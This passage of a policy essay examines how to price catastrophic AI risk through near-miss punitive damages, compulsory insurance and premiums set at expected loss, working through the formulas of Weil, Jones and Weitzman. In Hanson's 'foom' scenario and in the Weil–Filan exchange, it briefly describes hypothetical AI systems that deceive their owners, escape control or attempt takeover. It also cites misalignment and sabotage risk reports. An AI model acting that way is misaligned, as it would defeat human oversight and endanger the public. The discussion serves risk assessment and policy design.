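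A jury would know more than an official setting a tax, because it would be considering a single system that had already failed, and experts could use tests and simulations to estimate how much worse the failure might have been. But in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, the award depends on the risk that a reasonable developer would have estimated before deployment. The failure can help experts decide which routes to catastrophe to examine, but it should not raise their estimates of how likely those routes were. Weil conceded on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, in *Liability for AI Harms* (2025), that this makes punitive damages "quasi ex ante".

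Near-miss damages have two clearer advantages over charging in advance. First, Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability* that people who disagree about the danger do not have to agree on a figure before anyone can act. A developer that considers its systems safe can expect to pay little in damages, while a tax costs it money immediately. Second, the prospect of a near-miss award keeps encouraging care after deployment, while a fee already paid for a training run does not.

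### Dividing by the chance of paying

The $2 billion award in the clinical-trial example is large enough only if the developer was certain to face it. Suppose that at deployment there was a 20% chance of a near miss, and a 50% chance that the victims of one would discover the cause, sue and win. The developer then had a 10% chance of paying. A $2 billion award would cost it $200 million on average, a tenth of the expected harm. For the average payment to be $2 billion, the award has to be $20 billion:

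award = expected catastrophic harm ÷ chance that a near miss occurs and the victims prove their case.

The economists Polinsky and Shavell recommended a similar adjustment for punitive damages in general, but as Weil acknowledges, courts did not take their advice.

Weil's full formula can make the same correction. One plaintiff's punitive damages are

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>).

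Here N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own compensation, and C<sub>T</sub> is all the compensation the developer should have expected to pay. A 10% chance of paying $10 million makes C<sub>T</sub> $1 million. The hundred plaintiffs' compensation totals $10 million, ten times C<sub>T</sub>, so together they receive ten times N, or $20 billion. But Weil also says that estimating C<sub>T</sub> means working out how much compensable harm the system has actually done. A jury that did this would use $10 million for C<sub>T</sub> and award only $2 billion, a tenth of what deterrence requires.

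The last part of the formula compares different kinds of injury. E<sub>P</sub> measures how far the precautions that prevent this plaintiff's injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophe risk, E<sub>P</sub> is 1. If they reduce the catastrophe risk by only 10%, E<sub>P</sub> is 0.2. E<sub>A</sub> is the average of this measure across all compensable harms. Plaintiffs therefore receive more when the precautions against their kind of injury do more to reduce the catastrophe risk.

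### When the award exceeds the firm's assets

If a developer has only a small chance of having to pay, the award must be very large, and the developer may not have the money. The next table uses the developer from the earlier example, which has $50 billion of assets and runs a 0.1% risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $10 billion.

| Chance that a near miss occurs and victims prove their case | Award needed | Developer's average payment |
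|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 20% | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| 5% | $200 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 1% | $1 trillion | $500 million |

When the chance of a near miss is 20%, near-miss damages work as well as an accurate premium. The $1 billion of safety work that halves the catastrophe risk also halves the award, from $50 billion to $25 billion, and saves the developer $5 billion on average. When the chance is 1%, the same work reduces the award from $1 trillion to $500 billion. The developer would lose its whole $50 billion either way, so the work saves it nothing unless it also makes near misses less likely. Liability for the catastrophe itself has the same judgment-proof problem.

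Weil calculates how likely near misses would have to be for charging after them to give developers a full incentive to prevent a catastrophe. If a developer could pay or insure up to $1 trillion, near misses would need to be ten times as likely as a $10 trillion catastrophe, so a 0.1% risk of catastrophe would require a 1% chance of a near miss. But Weil told AXRP that the largest insurance policies were around $10 billion. If a court could collect only that much, a near miss would have to be certain at the same 0.1% risk. Weil adds that a weaker incentive might still achieve most of the benefit if the necessary safety measures are cheap.

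### Would a catastrophe give warning?

In *Foom Liability*, a blog post that preceded Weil's proposal, the economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect many near misses. "Foom" is a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, its values change, and it escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson observes that this requires many specific things to happen together, so there should be many more cases in which only some of them happen, such as when a system tries to hide its plans and fails.

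Hanson's proposed award is D = (M + H) × F<sup>k</sup>, where H is the harm to the victims, lawmakers choose M and F, and k is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm. The conditions include deception, self-improvement, theft and fighting the owners for control. With M at $10 million and F at 5, the developer would owe $500 million for $10 million of harm if two conditions contributed, and $12.5 billion if four did.

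Hanson wanted a policy that would cost little if the danger turned out to be small, and the formula leaves juries less to decide. Weil objects that the formula is fairly arbitrary. It gives every condition equal weight, many are matters of degree, and the result is only loosely related to the harm the developer risked. It also doesn't divide by the chance that the developer will pay, unless lawmakers allow for that when they choose M and F.

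The number of near misses depends on how dangerous systems fail. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that some takeover attempts would fail, and that some misaligned systems would care only about a short-term goal and not mind getting caught. Neither had data on how common such failures would be. Trout likewise objects that harms correlated with uninsurable risks may be hard to find. In *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024), Weil agrees that near-miss damages would not work for a catastrophe unlikely to give warning.

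Weil also acknowledges that the cheapest ways of preventing small harms may do little to prevent large ones. His formula partly corrects for this, because making near misses rarer reduces C<sub>T</sub> and so increases the award when one happens. But the developer can't pay more than its assets, however large the award. In the table, a developer that cuts its chance of paying from 5% to 1% saves $2 billion on average, even if the risk of catastrophe stays the same. It could reduce that chance by fixing only the minor failures, or by making them harder to trace.

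### Problems in court

To receive punitive damages, victims must first prove that the developer is liable. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would make this easier. If an AI system did something that would be a civil wrong when done by a human, and neither the user nor any firm that modified the system intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it, the developer would be liable without proof of carelessness. Weil's July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, argues that ordinary negligence law cannot hold developers liable for failures that current science is unable to predict or prevent. Ramakrishnan disagrees in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that a court can find that releasing a system that could fail in this way was itself careless. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had used unpredictability as a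 defence.

Punitive damages face a higher barrier because courts generally require malice or recklessness and dislike awards that are many times the compensation. The award in Weil's example is 200 times the compensation, or 2,000 times after dividing by a 10% chance of paying. Trout objects that this use of punitive damages would be unprecedented, might violate constitutional due process, and would require a change throughout tort law. Weil told AXRP that courts are unlikely to make the change themselves. He thinks legislatures could, and that a statute might also reduce the constitutional problem by giving companies notice.

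Trout also expects juries' estimates to be erratic and to leave out much of the available information. Weil argues, again to AXRP, that individual errors don't matter much if juries are right on average, because developers respond to the average award. This argument is weaker when awards approach a developer's total assets. Suppose the correct award is $50 billion, but half of juries would award $10 billion and the other half $90 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $50 billion in assets would pay only $30 billion on average, because it couldn't pay the last $40 billion of a $90 billion award.

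Even an accurate damages award might do little to improve safety. Trout argues that punitive damages give companies a noisy signal about what to fix, and that companies may find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Liability can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Ramakrishnan warns that a developer's own test results may help plaintiffs show that it knew about a danger. A premium could also discourage testing if bad results raised it, unless the government made the tests compulsory.

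### Insurance that grows with capability

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A regulator would set the required cover based on the worst harm a system could plausibly do. The developer could deploy the system only if it could buy that cover at an affordable price or raise enough capital from investors instead. This requirement would make larger awards collectible and restrain developers that don't believe in the danger, since they would have to convince an insurer. Weil still recommended combining it with strict liability and punitive damages in a talk announced in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

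The insurance requirement weakens Weil's objection to charging in advance. To set a price, the insurer has to estimate before deployment how likely a near miss is and how large a risk the jury would find. This includes the estimate that Weil considers impractical for a tax. The insurer has its own money at stake and can refuse to sell, but it would base its premium on court awards, so the premium would be too low wherever near misses are rare. Weil and Arnold make the related point that compulsory insurance stops tracking risk if companies are not held liable for the harm they do.

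Weil would let the regulator ask a court to forbid, or impose conditions on, the training or deployment of systems that insurance and punitive damages cannot handle. His examples include a system with a 5% chance of causing human extinction and one with a much smaller chance of causing severe harm, probably without warning.

### Using both without charging twice

A developer that pays a full premium and is also liable for full near-miss damages pays twice for the same risk. Suppose its project carries $10 billion of expected harm, and it has a 20% chance of having to pay $50 billion in near-miss damages. It would owe a $10 billion premium and, on average, another $10 billion in damages. Being charged twice might lead it to abandon a project that was worth its risks.

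The government could avoid this by charging a premium only for the part of the risk that near-miss damages don't cover. If the developer had a 5% chance of paying damages and still had $50 billion after paying the premium, it would expect to pay $2.5 billion, so the premium would be $7.5 billion. For a catastrophe that would give no warning, the premium would be the full $10 billion. But the government would have to estimate the chance of a proven near miss as well as the chance of the catastrophe.

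Another possibility is to charge the full premium and use near-miss damages to correct it. Suppose the government estimates the expected harm from a model at $1 billion and charges that amount. After a near miss, a jury finds that internal tests, which the developer never showed the government, implied an expected harm of $2 billion. The developer therefore underpaid by $1 billion. If it had a 10% chance of paying damages, the award should be $10 billion, which brings its average total payment to $2 billion.

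The court has to subtract the premium before dividing by the chance of paying. If it instead deducted the $1 billion premium from the full $20 billion award, the developer would pay $2.9 billion on average. If the premium had been accurate, the court would make no punitive award, and the victims would receive only compensation. If the premium turned out to be too high, the developer should get a refund, because otherwise developers would overpay on average.

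This kind of correction would give developers a reason to show the government their test results. It would not reward them for avoiding the tests, because Weil's standard covers what a developer should have known as well as what it did know. But the indemnity would have to exclude these awards, or the government would pay the penalty for information the developer had withheld from it.

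## How large would a premium at expected loss be?

The $10 billion premium in the earlier examples comes from invented numbers. To calculate a real one, a government would have to put a money value on each possible catastrophe, estimate its probability, and decide how much of that probability to attribute to a single developer or training run. The money value is the easiest of these to estimate, although it depends heavily on whose lives the government counts.

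### The value of a life

Governments put a money value on deaths when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They use the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) reports that US agencies routinely use values of around $10 million or more.

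At that value, the $10 trillion catastrophe in the earlier examples equals a million deaths, with no economic damage counted. That is roughly the death toll of COVID-19 in the US, which Jones puts at about 1.3 million.

The same arithmetic applies to extinction. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 the United States produces per person each year. Jones points out that the $100,000 would protect all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40 or more. If the risk arose once in the next 10 to 20 years, avoiding it would be worth 5–10% of income a year.

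Valuing about 340 million Americans at $10 million each gives a total of $3.4 quadrillion, or $3,400 trillion. The table shows this total multiplied by a range of probabilities, then how the premium grows when more people are counted.

| Probability of extinction | Americans alive today | Americans plus one future generation | Whole world, lives valued by income | Whole world, $10 million per life |
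|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $34 trillion | $102 trillion | $136 trillion | $830 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $3.4 trillion | $10.2 trillion | $13.6 trillion | $83 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $340 billion | $1.02 trillion | $1.36 trillion | $8.3 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $34 billion | $102 billion | $136 billion | $830 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $3.4 billion | $10.2 billion | $13.6 billion | $83 billion |
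| 1 in 10 million | $340 million | $1.02 billion | $1.36 billion | $8.3 billion |

The figures are more reliable for small probabilities than for large ones, because the value of a statistical life reflects how people treat small risks. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death could not pay $10 million to avoid certain death. Similarly, the full $3.4 quadrillion is more than a century of American output.

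The premium would also be smaller if the catastrophe were some years away. In Jones's model, a typical American's remaining life is worth about 180 times a year's consumption if the danger comes now, but about 120 times if it comes in ten years, because the person would have fewer years left to lose and because Jones discounts the future slightly. A ten-year delay would therefore lower every figure in the table by a third.

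The premium would cover smaller catastrophes as well as extinction. If the $10 trillion catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 1,000, it adds $10 billion to the premium. Killing every American would be 340 times as costly, so extinction adds more than $10 billion only if its probability is above 1 in 340,000.

### Whose lives count

If the US government counts only Americans when it sets the premium, the premium will deter too weakly, because harm to foreigners is also an externality. Counting all 8.3 billion people at $10 million each makes the premium about 24 times as large.

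However, people with less money pay less to avoid risk, so poorer countries generally use lower values of a statistical life. Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, cites studies suggesting that this value rises by 0.5–1% for every 1% rise in income. At 1%, the value is proportional to income, and the world total is only about four times the American one because the world economy is about four times as large. A government might still refuse to pass a law that charges developers less for endangering poor people.

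Counting future people could raise the premium even more. Jones considers adding one future generation, equal in size to the present population. A newborn has about twice as many years ahead as the average American, who is around 40, so Jones values each future life at twice as much as a present one. Including this generation triples the premium. Jones also cites the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill, who emphasise that trillions of people may live in the future. At $10 million each, a trillion future people would raise the premium for a one-in-a-million risk to about $10 trillion.

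The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner made an early calculation of this kind in *Catastrophe* (2004). Physicists had concluded that collisions in an accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory were extremely unlikely to create a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion and assumed an annual probability of 1 in 10 million, so the expected cost of running the accelerator was $60 million a year. That valuation is only about $100,000 for each person then alive. At $10 million per life, with today's population and the same probability, the expected cost would be $8.3 billion a year, almost 140 times as much.

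### Spending on safety

Jones's main question is how much society should spend to reduce the risk. The comparison that prompted it is with COVID-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In the model, a typical person divides income between ordinary consumption, c, and safety spending, x. A catastrophe may happen at the end of the period, with probability δ(x). The person chooses x to maximise

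u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV.

Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming now, V is the value of life afterwards if nothing goes wrong, and β discounts that value because it comes later. The best amount of safety spending follows the same rule as in Shavell's model of accidents.

Jones assumes that spending has diminishing returns and cannot remove all of the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ<sub>0</sub> + φδ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−αNx</sup>.

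The risk without spending is δ<sub>0</sub>, the share of it that spending could remove is φ, the number of people is N, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline case, the risk without spending is 1%, half of it is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The catastrophe would occur after ten years.

With these values, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The figure falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable. Adding one future generation raises it to 29.5%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, including initial risks from zero to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but in 33.1% of the simulations it was zero, usually because the risk was low and spending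 did little to reduce it.

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with Jones's value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person, but it would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. The model appears to count only one year of lost consumption as the cost, although the spending lasts ten years. If it counted all ten, even the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline case would return only about 40 cents, so the best amount to spend would be zero. The simulations use the same equation, so their average is probably too high as well.

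Spending would be worthwhile again if precautions were more effective. The developer in the earlier examples halves its risk for $1 billion. Jones's baseline assumes that halving the removable risk would cost a year of national output, or about $29 trillion. Jones has no data on which is closer to the truth, and Lashkari notes that what safety investment would involve is less clear for AI than it was for COVID-19.

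The premiums in the table depend only on the value of the lives and the probability of losing them, so none of this affects them. A developer that imposes a 1-in-100,000 risk on Americans should pay $34 billion even if no precaution could reduce the risk. It could then avoid the charge only by not building the system. Jones's model leaves out this deterrent effect because it assumes that AI development will go ahead whatever society spends. But Jones does conclude that developers' incentives are almost certainly inefficient, and suggests a tax on AI chips as one possible way to correct them.

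### What the probability estimates measure

The most widely quoted probabilities come from a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024. Jones reports that the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and that the averages were above 10%. An existential catastrophe doesn't have to kill everyone, and Lashkari asks about outcomes, such as an extreme concentration of power, that the value of a statistical life can't price.

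Lashkari also warns that the questions' wording and the respondents' overconfidence may have distorted the survey's results. He quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who complains that the questions focus on how much people should worry, with too little careful analysis of the risks.

A government that used such a survey would also have to choose between the median and the average. Suppose nine experts put the risk from a system at 1 in a million and the tenth puts it at 1%. The median is 1 in a million, so the premium for American lives would be $3.4 billion. The average is about 1 in 1,000, which makes the premium $3.4 trillion. If the government trusts all ten experts equally, it has to use the average to calculate expected loss, so a single pessimist could determine almost the whole premium.

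Some prominent researchers give much higher estimates. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton in *The Problem* as suggesting a 10% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion a risk above 50%. They themselves expect human extinction if anyone uses anything like current methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. To turn this conditional forecast into a premium, an official would also need to estimate the chance that a particular training run produces superintelligence.

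*Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, September 2026) reports a similar estimate from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month gave the estimate's time frame as a decade and added that Hubinger considered current models low-risk. His estimate therefore mostly concerns systems that do not exist yet, and is of little use for deciding what a developer should pay for a model it is training now.

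Developers' assessments are closer to what is needed to set a premium, because they concern particular models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) covers the models that Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025. It rates the risk that their misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's rating of misalignment risk rose from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August.

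Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August assessment for the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They tentatively agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards were reassuring. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and based entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

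METR later had much more access when it studied a different danger, that AI systems would speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If limited capability keeps the risk low, a premium that is right for one model could be far too small for the next.

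Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the "expected harm from known misalignment" as low, but a government would need a dollar figure for that harm to set the premium. If one official took "low" to mean a probability of 1 in 10,000 and another took it to mean 1 in 10 million, their charges would be $340 billion and $340 million.

There may be no reliable way to decide between them yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Trout's proposed survey would set the fee scale for longer than that, about a year.

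### One developer's share of the risk

One laboratory ran the collider, so Posner did not have to divide its risk between operators. Suppose Jones's 1% describes the risk from all frontier AI over the next decade, during which developers complete 100 frontier training runs. Dividing the risk equally would assign each run a risk of 1 in 10,000. The premium per run would be $340 billion for American lives alone, which is more than most developers earn in a year. Equal shares would probably be wrong because the most capable models are likely to pose most of the risk.

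Dividing up the total also assumes that every run adds to it. A Pigouvian tax should reflect marginal risk, the increase in the probability of catastrophe from one firm's decision. A firm's marginal risk may be much smaller than the total risk from its system if a rival would have built the same system anyway.

Suppose a system carries $10 billion of expected harm and is worth $8 billion to whichever of two American developers builds it. Each developer can truthfully say that if it held back, the other would go ahead. If the government accepts this argument and charges nothing, one of them builds the system and society loses $2 billion. If the government would charge either developer the full $10 billion, neither builds it. A rival therefore doesn't justify a discount when the rival would have to pay the same premium.

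The argument is stronger when the rival is abroad and the premium does not apply to it. If a foreign developer would certainly build an equally dangerous system instead, stopping the American system prevents no harm and gives up $8 billion of benefits. If there is a 60% chance that the foreign developer would build it, the American developer adds only $4 billion of expected harm, so the project is still worth doing.

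However, the government should not simply take 60% off the bill, because that would also take 60% off the reward for safety. Spending $1 billion on safety work that halves its risk would save the developer $2 billion instead of $5 billion. With a 90% discount, the work would save only $500 million, so the developer would not do it.

A fixed credit avoids this problem. The government would charge $10 billion for the risk from the American system, then subtract $6 billion for the harm expected from the foreign system it replaces. After the safety work, the charge would fall to $5 billion while the credit stayed at $6 billion, so the government would owe the developer $1 billion. The payment makes economic sense because the safer system replaces a more dangerous one, but every developer would have a reason to exaggerate how likely its foreign rivals were to build a system and how reckless they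 were.

### Leaders and followers

Rivals often stay in the market and build similar systems a few months after the leader. How much expected harm a follower adds then depends on the kind of danger. Suppose a new capability would help terrorists and create a 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction in each year that anyone offers it. A developer that introduces it a year before everyone else adds $34 billion of expected harm to Americans. A follower that sells the same capability to people who could already buy it might add only a tenth as much.

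If the danger is that a system escapes its developer's control, each new system is another chance for disaster. A follower could then add as much risk as the leader did, or more if it is less careful. The leader may also be responsible for some of the followers' risk, because its success attracts investment and encourages rivals to hurry.

Charging followers less for the first kind of danger would also give developers a reason to let someone else go first. Governments and companies would then have more time to prepare defences.

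Some developers believe that their presence at the frontier makes everyone safer. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to Nathan Calvin, whose criticisms included the company's $500 billion of computing deals and its heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei describes a "race to the top", arguing that a company raises standards across the industry by showing that it can build AI responsibly, and that it has much more influence if its models are among the best. As evidence, he lists commercially costly decisions such as supporting state AI laws and restricting what Anthropic's models will do in biology.

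If Amodei is right, Anthropic's marginal risk could be negative, and a premium based only on the danger of its models would overcharge it. But any developer could make this claim, and nobody can observe how the industry would have behaved without that developer.

Biologists have had a similar argument about dangerous experiments. In 2012, researchers created strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. Supporters said the work would improve vaccines and surveillance, and critics feared that it could cause the pandemic it was supposed to prevent. The US government then commissioned a study, in which analysts quantified the risk of an accident but could describe the benefits only qualitatively.

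*Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposes pricing only the risk and adding that price to the cost of the research grant. Reviewers would then decide whether the expected scientific benefits justified the full cost. A similar rule for AI would charge Anthropic for the danger of its own models without trying to measure its influence on competitors. If the government believed that influence was beneficial, it could pay for it separately.

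### Estimating losses from scenarios

Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to price the risk but don't calculate a premium. Laboratories could be required to buy liability insurance, or a public body could estimate the risk and convert expected deaths into money using the value of a statistical life. For a laboratory accident, an assessor can break the path to a pandemic into steps and estimate the probability of each from accident records and models of how diseases spread. Those records are incomplete, but AI developers have no comparable record of accidents that could lead to a catastrophe.

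The public assessment would also cover research that helped a terrorist, where a court might never establish who was liable. Farquhar and colleagues worry that laboratories would lobby for low estimates, and that a public body, unlike an insurer, would lose no money by giving in. To save on administration, they suggest setting one price for a category of similar experiments instead of assessing every project. For AI, this would bring back the problem of charging careful and careless developers the same amount. They also advise against raising a laboratory's price after it reports an accident, because that would give laboratories a reason not to report accidents.

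More recently, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) proposed starting with the size of the losses. They want the US government to copy an annual exercise from its terrorism insurance programme, in which the Treasury invents a detailed attack and insurers calculate what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Most insurers must take part, and at least 90% of the relevant ones reply. The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year.

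A government could use the loss estimates directly to set a premium. The estimate for an attack on nuclear power plants exceeded $240 billion. An AI disaster of that size with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would add $240 million to the premium. But insurers estimate insurance losses, such as property damage, interrupted business and workers' compensation. The government would have to add the value of the lives lost, which would be most of the total for the worst disasters. Carpenter and his co-authors accept that AI catastrophes could also be much larger than terrorist attacks, and that one might set off others.

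The terrorism exercise estimates the cost of an attack but not its probability. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) describes a fuller process in which one group writes detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of underwriters estimates their likelihood and cost. Repeating this would gradually add disasters that nobody had imagined. It could also reduce exaggerated fears, since a frightening scenario may look much less likely once someone has to write down every step.

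Underwriters would still be guessing at the probability of events that have never happened. If they disagreed by a factor of two about the cost of a disaster, their premiums would differ by the same factor, but if one put the probability at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 10 million, their premiums would differ by a factor of 100. Better estimates of the losses would not resolve the disagreement about probability.

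## Should the premium equal expected loss or exceed it?

In the textbook case, it would be a mistake for an official to add a safety margin to the premium, even if one underwriter puts the risk at 1 in 100,000 and another at 1 in 10 million. A premium equal to expected harm already leads the developer to buy the precautions worth buying and build the systems worth building. At a higher premium, it may buy precautions that cost more than the harm they prevent, or abandon systems whose benefits exceed their risks. The size of a catastrophe does not change this, because a $10 trillion loss already adds 1,000 times as much to expected harm as an equally likely $10 billion loss.

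Anyone who wants a premium above the expected loss therefore has to show that going ahead costs society more than the expected loss in dollars, or that the official's estimate of that loss is too low.

### Proportional and fixed loadings

A loading can rise and fall with the estimated risk, or it can be a fixed sum. The developer in the earlier examples owes $10 billion for a 0.1% risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Suppose the only available precaution would cost $6 billion and halve the risk. It would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, so society is better off without it.

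| Premium | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving | Does the developer buy it for $6 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | No |
| Expected loss plus 50% | $15 billion | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion | Yes, and society loses $1 billion |
| Expected loss plus $5 billion | $15 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion | No |

Both loadings raise the initial bill to $15 billion, but only the proportional one changes how careful the developer is. The fixed loading affects only whether the developer goes ahead.

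A proportional loading is right when the estimate is too low by a known factor. Suppose the official's method reliably finds only two-thirds of the true risk. When the official estimates 0.1%, the true risk is 0.15% and the expected harm is $15 billion. Halving the risk would then prevent $7.5 billion of expected harm, so the $6 billion precaution is worth buying after all. With a 50% loading, the precaution also lowers the developer's premium by $7.5 billion, so the developer has reason to buy it. A fixed loading could correct the initial premium, but halving the risk would then save the developer only $5 billion, less than the precaution costs.

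A fixed loading is right when the estimate leaves out a danger that the safety work doesn't affect. If nobody asked the experts about a kind of disaster that adds $5 billion of expected harm with or without the safety work, the premium should be $5 billion higher either way.

### Losses that fall on everyone at once

An insurer that covers 100,000 houses against fire can predict its total claims fairly closely, because most fires are independent. Each owner swaps a large uncertain loss for a small certain one, and hardly any risk remains. A $10 trillion catastrophe does not average out, because it makes nearly everyone poorer at the same time, and a dollar matters more to people when they have less.

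*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) measures this effect with a coefficient of risk aversion and takes 2 as a plausible value. At that value, a person who loses half their income values an extra dollar four times as much as before. The harm when everyone loses a fraction f of their income is then the dollar loss multiplied by 1/(1 − f).

If the catastrophe took $10 trillion out of a single year's national income of about $30 trillion, f would be a third and the multiplier 1.5, a proportional loading of 50%. If people could spread the loss over ten years, f and the loading would both be about 3%.

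Deaths need little or no loading of this kind, because the value of a statistical life already reflects how much people dislike the risk of dying. If the $10 trillion stands for a million deaths at $10 million each, the 50% loading would count that aversion twice. The risk-aversion argument therefore supports a loading only on the economic damage, which would be the smaller part of the harm in the worst disasters.

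### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman's own argument concerns disasters whose size nobody can confidently limit. He assumes that future living standards follow a bell curve, in which extreme outcomes are very improbable, but people have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the widths that remain possible produces a curve that looks almost the same in the middle but has fat tails, meaning that the probability of an outcome falls much more slowly as the outcome gets worse.

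Meanwhile, the value of an extra dollar rises steeply as people approach destitution. With a coefficient of 2, someone who has lost 99% of their consumption values a dollar 10,000 times as much as before. In Weitzman's model, as losses get larger, the value of a dollar grows faster than the probability of disaster shrinks. When he adds up all the possible outcomes, he finds that people should be willing to give up an infinite amount today for one guaranteed dollar in the future. More data does not change this result, because any finite amount leaves some doubt about the width of the curve.

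Weitzman gets a finite answer by assuming that consumption cannot fall below a minimum, which depends on how much society would pay to avoid ruin. The minimum is about 1% of today's consumption if people value survival at 100 times their annual consumption, and about 0.1% if they value it at 1,000 times. The dismal theorem is that the answer grows without limit as the value placed on survival rises, however much data people have. A cost-benefit analysis may therefore depend mostly on that value, which nobody knows how to choose.

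Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replies that fat tails are not enough to produce this result. The value of a dollar also has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. Under that assumption, society would have to pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 100 billion billion. Nordhaus thinks people would tolerate such a tiny risk, as they do when they put a finite value on preventing one death.

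He also argues that scientists can often put bounds on the uncertain quantity. For climate change, he uses 400,000 years of ice-core data to set an upper limit on how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles, but nobody has a comparable record for AI.

Nordhaus then examines how output changed over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output per person fell by more than half in 1.1% of cases. But the frequency of declines fell quickly enough with their size that the theorem would apply only if people were about twice as risk-averse as Weitzman assumes. This is weak evidence about a global catastrophe, because a country ruined by war could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it.

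Weitzman and Nordhaus disagree more about the mathematics than about policy. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details, and Nordhaus lists "robotic enslavement" among extreme events that deserve careful attention.

A premium should therefore include the worst outcomes in expected harm, rather than add a percentage to an estimate that omits them. A 50% loading on the $10 billion premium adds $5 billion, while including a 1-in-100,000 chance that every American dies adds $34 billion. The $34 billion values each life at $10 million, or about 118 times annual output per person, which is close to the lower of Weitzman's two valuations. He warns that the lower valuation may be much too low for the survival of civilisation. At 1,000 times annual output per person, the addition would be almost $290 billion.

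Uncertainty about the probability does not justify a loading either, if the official uses the average probability. Suppose the risk of the $10 trillion catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.19%. The average is 0.1%, so the premium is still $10 billion.

### Estimates that lean low

The official's average may be too low. In an auction, the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value, a problem known as the winner's curse. Trout expects a version of this in AI, with the most successful developers being those that most underestimate the danger, since companies that worry less may move faster.

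If an official sets the premium, a developer's optimism does not weaken the incentive it creates. A developer that believes its system is perfectly safe still owes $10 billion, and still saves $5 billion by halving the official estimate. Optimism matters if the official relies on the developer's own risk assessments. A proportional loading could then correct the bias, but only if the official knew how large the bias was. There are no past AI catastrophes to check the estimates against, so a loading of 50% would be a guess.

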